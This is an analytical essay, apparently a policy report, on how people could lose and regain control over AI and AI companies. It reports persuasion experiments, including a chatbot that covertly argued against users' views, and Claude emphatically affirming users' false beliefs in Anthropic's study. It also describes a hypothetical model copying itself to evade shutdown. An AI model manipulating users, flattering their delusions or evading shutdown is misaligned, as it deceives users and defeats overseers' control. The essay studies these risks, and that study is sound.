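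Companies can put pressure on critics through the courts. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Encode's lawyer said the company had also demanded his private messages about California's AI bill. Legal costs are a far heavier burden for a small group than for OpenAI. TechRadar reports that data-centre developers have begun to sue over projects that communities have blocked, and a few expensive defeats could make local councils more cautious about blocking them.

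By December 2026, the scenario's third step had not happened in the United States. Protesters were stopping projects and voters were changing local law, though some of the means to discourage them were in place. China does block protest. Demonstrators need permission, which they rarely get, the only legal unions answer to the Communist Party, and censors delete calls to gather. These restrictions predate modern AI, which has made them cheaper to enforce. European countries generally allow protest, but some have become stricter about disruption, as Britain did with its Public Order Act of 2023.

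### Could AI companies change people's minds?

An AI company that cannot stop people from voting could try to influence how they vote, and many of them may already talk to its AI every day. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 measured how persuasive AI can be, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion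 by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

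In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for it. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. But in a follow-up five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

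All of these people had agreed to sit through an argument as part of a study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what an AI company might do in secret. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 users at random. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI system openly tried to change their minds.

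The one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the secret campaign, which moved them by 0.034. The conversation's effect would equal a shift of 21 percentage points in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The campaign's effect would equal a shift of 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot found a chance to mention basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never saw an argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But the rarity of the arguments doesn't explain everything, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no easier to persuade. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is also much less persuasive than 15 minutes of argument.

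Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People would notice a cruder attempt sooner. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, which quickly became a public scandal. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

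A determined company could do better than the experiment did. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive. People in the study also knew they might encounter persuasion. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, and opinions about a famous candidate or a divisive issue would be harder to change. Even if a third of all voters used the same chatbot and it moved them by a full percentage point, the overall result would change by only a third of a point. That could decide a very close election, but it would not let a company ignore the public.

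Campaigns that openly use AI companies' products may give those companies more influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute rely on AI to persuade people, the developer can favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A model might write strong leaflets in favour of a data centre and weak ones against it. Outsiders could detect this by giving the model matching requests for each side and comparing the answers, but they would have to keep checking because a company can change its model at any time.

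## Could lost control be recovered, and what would prevent the loss?

Voters can correct a bad decision about AI only if someone can still undo it. The influence people have today is a poor guide to whether that will be possible. East Germans had almost no say over their government in 1988, but they voted in a free election in March 1990. A country could also hold honest elections while its civil service forgot how to work without its AI supplier, which would make the decision to rely on that supplier hard to undo.

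Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat present influence and the chance of keeping or regaining it as separate quantities. They represent influence by a number, *H*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The chance is a conditional probability:

*Q* = P(people keep or regain their influence | a particular harmful process)

East Germany had a low *H* in 1988, but the loss was not permanent. In the country with the forgetful civil service, *H* might be high and *Q* low. Nobody has a scale for measuring *H*, and any value of *Q* is a forecast. Even decades without recovery would not prove it impossible, so anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain what prevents recovery.

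### What could block the way back

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, names several obstacles to recovering control. AI systems that were in charge would have to agree to give power back. People might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision-making bodies would be complicated and expensive. Lost skills and high costs could keep people from regaining control even if every AI system obeyed its instructions.

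Essential services already depend on a few software suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Most organisations recovered within days because technicians could remove the faulty file by hand. A benefits agency that had dismissed its claims staff would have nobody to process claims by hand if its AI failed.

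Some evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, but in only 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Institutions can also relearn a skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. It was able to do this because many people still knew how to navigate that way.

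The time available for relearning is very uncertain. Sahoo took the simulation's rates of decline from research on outsourcing and neglected skills, and also tried a range of others. An institution's ability to question AI halves in about 14 years at the lowest rates and about two years at the highest. A government that noticed the problem after five years could probably rehire experienced people if the decline were slow, but might find few left if it were fast.

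A government may still be able to take over an AI company when shutting it down would do too much harm. In 2008 the British government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland because its collapse would have been disastrous. The government ended up owning most of the bank, which got a new chief executive, and the cash machines kept working. A government could do the same with an AI company if it had people who could run one. But the staff who understood the systems might leave for a rival, and if AI did most of the company's work, the government would have to trust that AI.

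### Losing the means to stop AI development

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines the narrower question of whether governments could still stop companies from training more advanced AI if they decided they had to. He wants to keep open the option of controlling chips, since training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of them, and that many are hard to hide. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, gather all large groups of chips in monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let rival states check compliance. People could keep using existing AI.

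Barnett lists 15 developments that would undermine this plan and rates how easily governments could reverse them:

| Rating | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; untracked chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
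| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new kinds of AI; the creation of a dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive by itself |

Advanced chips are fairly easy to track at present, because a few factories make nearly all of them and large data centres hold most of them. Smuggling and ordinary sales scatter them, and governments that expect a ban might scatter them further by stockpiling chips in secret. A state could search for hidden chips later, but it would also have to convince its rivals that it had found them all. If somebody learned to fool the monitoring equipment, states could still switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the AI that ran on them.

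More efficient training is harder to deal with. By some estimates, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and by others as much as 60-fold. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be trained in the same time on 100 chips after a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster one. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites, and existing models become more capable when they can reason for longer. Governments might therefore have to restrict research as well. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them, but this would achieve little once AI could do the research.

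Once trained, a dangerous model needs only a few chips to run. The leading free models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer can delete its copies, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that none survive. If the model could copy itself to new computers and evade shutdown, governments might have to consider turning off the internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high in the atmosphere. Even the pulses might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

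Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to advanced AI, and the ratings are his own judgement. The general pattern is still convincing, because engineers would remember an efficient method even after a new law restrained their company. In the gradual scenario, companies' influence may be reversible, but if their lobbying delays restrictions for three years, the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls at least 27-fold over that time.

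Progress in AI efficiency makes AI development harder to stop, but it can also make AI companies easier to restrain, an advantage the ratings leave out. A hospital that runs a free model on its own computers, for example, depends less on OpenAI or Google. Barnett would rather small buyers rented computing power from large cloud companies than owned chips. That would make chips easier to track, but it would entrench the cloud companies.

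### Would anyone notice in time?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most of the work on this problem can wait, because people will understand a gradual process much better once it is under way and will have more capable AI to help them respond. Barnett recommends acting early, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. Fujimoto and Benz warn that in military AI, people may lose control in steps too subtle to detect until they have already given up their authority. Davidson's argument is stronger for harms that people feel, such as unemployment, than for lost expertise, which an organisation may not notice until it has to overrule the AI.

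Several researchers have proposed measurements that could give a warning. Kulveit and colleagues would track the labour share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of popular culture that comes mainly from AI, and the complexity of new laws. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that figures on AI use don't separate helpful uses from harmful ones. For example, a programmer whose AI writes all the code may have more control over the finished product than before.

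Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure who can settle a decision. They call a group decisive if its members can determine the outcome whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if it would lose that power by losing any member. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive group, so there are ten such groups. As AI systems take over seats, the number of groups made up only of people drops quickly:

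| Seats held by AI | Minimal decisive groups made up only of people |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

With two AI members, the three people can decide by themselves only if they all agree. With three AI members, the two people can't decide anything without an AI system's vote, although they still have 40% of the seats.

In the model's end state, one minimal group decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a sign that the loss of control is irreversible, but a dictator's inner circle would also fit the definition, and dictatorships have fallen. Counting votes can also miss what they call agenda control. If AI cuts 200 proposals to three before a five-member committee meets, people may cast all five votes without hearing about the other 197.

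For everyday monitoring, RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. The override rate may fall simply because the AI has improved, so a better test is to plant mistakes. An agency could slip 100 plainly wrong recommendations into a month's work and count how many its officials caught. One reader of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warned that this would mainly catch failures the testers expected. It would also miss officials who spot a real error but say nothing because they fear liability.

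In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Its developers include his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus. They have to define what it means for a group of people to want something, and estimate whether events would have gone differently if the group had wanted something else. Duvenaud called this a very hard problem. In July 2026 Metaculus listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence by 2030 and threats to American democracy, but none with that name.

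### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, is the largest study so far of disempowerment in real use. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for signs that a user might come to believe something false or leave moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. On test cases, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

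The most common problem was severe potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, Claude agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or spies were following them. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

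These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that trained its AI to please users could make the problem worse.

The study can't show whether institutions are slipping out of human control, because it examined only consumer conversations, one at a time. It assessed whether a person's beliefs, judgements and actions were accurate and authentic in their situation. By that standard, a civil servant who uses Claude sensibly all day has lost nothing, even if the ministry is gradually losing everyone who could do the work without it. A low rate of potential harm to individuals can therefore coexist with heavy reliance on AI. Software development, for example, accounted for about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest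 rates of potential harm, at under 1%, but it is also where people have delegated the most work to AI.

### What governments can still do

American authorities could still put pressure on the largest AI companies in 2026 without any new law. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios, Anthropic thought the investigation might bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed.

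Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and of encouraging delusions and assisting or failing to discourage suicide. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

These cases are evidence against the idea that control has already been lost, since a fully entrenched company would have little to fear from a subpoena. However, they concern harm to individual customers. Consumer law gives a parent or an attorney general grounds to sue over what a chatbot told a child, but it does little about a tax office that can no longer work without a chatbot. The FTC had also proposed in July to treat some state AI laws as invalid, so it was investigating AI companies while also helping them against the states.

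### Taxing AI or owning it

Remedies for the first steps of the scenario are meant to spread the wealth before it turns into political power. One is a token tax, a surcharge on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and developers charge for. Under the proposal in *Position*, a 10% tax would add ten cents to each dollar of a customer's bill. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without an AI company, such as Greece or Argentina, could still raise money from AI, and developers could not avoid the tax by moving their data centres.

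To stop under-reporting, cloud companies would compare developers' token counts with their own records. If that failed, tax offices would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Only the last of these checks would work today. Companies could also escape the tax by running free models on their own computers. *Position* proposes a register of advanced chips to find these companies. The United States might also impose tariffs on European countries, as it threatened to do over their earlier taxes on digital services. A joint European tax would be harder to defeat than separate national ones.

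The tax's biggest weakness is that, to avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to final consumers. Brackwater, the hypothetical company that replaced 100,000 clerks, sells to employers, so the $2.5 billion they pay it would be exempt. An ordinary consumption tax would collect something later, when the employers' owners and customers spent their savings, but then most of the revenue would come from that general tax.

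Public ownership would give people a direct claim on the profits. A fund could buy shares in AI, chip and cloud companies and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. But a government that pays everyone's income has great power over them, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution only moves the problem to the state. Alaska's experience partly supports this fear. In 2016 its governor vetoed about half of the year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Voters could still respond, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised to pay more. Individual accounts and an independent board would make it harder for a government to take money from such a fund, as long as courts and elections still protected them.

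A government that depends on dividends from AI companies also loses money whenever it restrains them. Owning shares doesn't guarantee the government control, either. When the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

### Limiting political money

Campaign Legal Center wants to end unlimited election spending. This would limit AI companies' influence more directly than disclosure rules would, but the Supreme Court has treated such spending as protected speech since *Citizens United* in 2010. In 2024 about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the following year. Overturning *Citizens United* by constitutional amendment would require the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

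Limits would also restrict the Public First network, which spends on candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Public funding of campaigns avoids both problems, because it funds more political speech without restricting any. New York City, for example, gives participating candidates for city office $8 for each eligible dollar they raise from small local donors.

Campaign rules don't cover lobbying after a law passes, which is the main gap in European countries that already ban company donations. Legislators need their own experts to judge what lobbyists tell them, but the US Congress closed one source of such expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

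### Legal limits on delegation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that any group able to settle a security or other high-stakes decision include a minimum number of people. They also want organisations to check regularly whether they could return to human decision-making. Trump's ban on Anthropic showed that many civilian agencies could change suppliers. A drill in which an agency worked without any AI for a week would be a harder test.

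A rule like this can easily lead to people signing off on decisions without reviewing them. Duvenaud also expects politicians of every party to promise human oversight but not deliver it, because competition will make it too costly. European courts have at least found a way to deal with token approval. EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even when a bank employee formally approves or refuses the loan. A similar rule in China would bind officials only as far as the Communist Party wanted.

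Davidson objects more fundamentally that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He thinks aligned AI could give people more effective control by getting them more of what they want. He compares leaving decisions to humans when aligned AI is available to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and says refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake.

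I think he is right about a system that people have good evidence to trust. A rigid ban would then cause deaths, for instance if AI diagnosed cancer better than any doctor. But people could misjudge that evidence. They can protect themselves by making delegation reversible, with an expiry date on each authorisation and enough trained staff to resume the work. They could then recover if the AI turned out to be bad, and would lose only the money spent on reserve staff if it was good. Competitors without reserve staff would have lower costs, so the law would have to require everyone to keep them.

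Davidson also suggests that many oversight problems would disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow this, since an AI good enough to organise effective protest could also help organise a coup.

### Agreements to slow down

An agreement between the United States and China could change the outcome of the delegation game by giving each side reason to believe the other was holding back. Barnett's plan would do this for the training of advanced AI. Neither government wants foreign inspectors in its military data centres, but Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales records could replace some inspections.

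A government that tracks every large group of chips, restricts research and interviews scientists gains power that it could use against its critics. This danger is serious, and it grows with delay. Inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of large sites while training needs 100,000 chips, but they would have to search ordinary offices if it needed only 100. An early agreement could therefore be less intrusive than a late one. Mutual inspection would protect states from each other, but citizens would still need courts and legislatures that could stop abuses by their own government.

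AI companies might also restrain themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

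They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Better predictors have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better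 at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous. This is a good objection to using perplexity, but it doesn't rule out a limit that combines several measures.

Any such agreement also has to comply with competition law. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

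The subscribers' worry is reasonable even if their suit fails, because an agreement among the leading developers could protect their own position as well as the public. A limit set by Congress would be safer in this respect. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a statute and all obey it, and the statute would also bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. DeepSeek and Alibaba could still train more advanced models in China unless Beijing adopted a similar limit.
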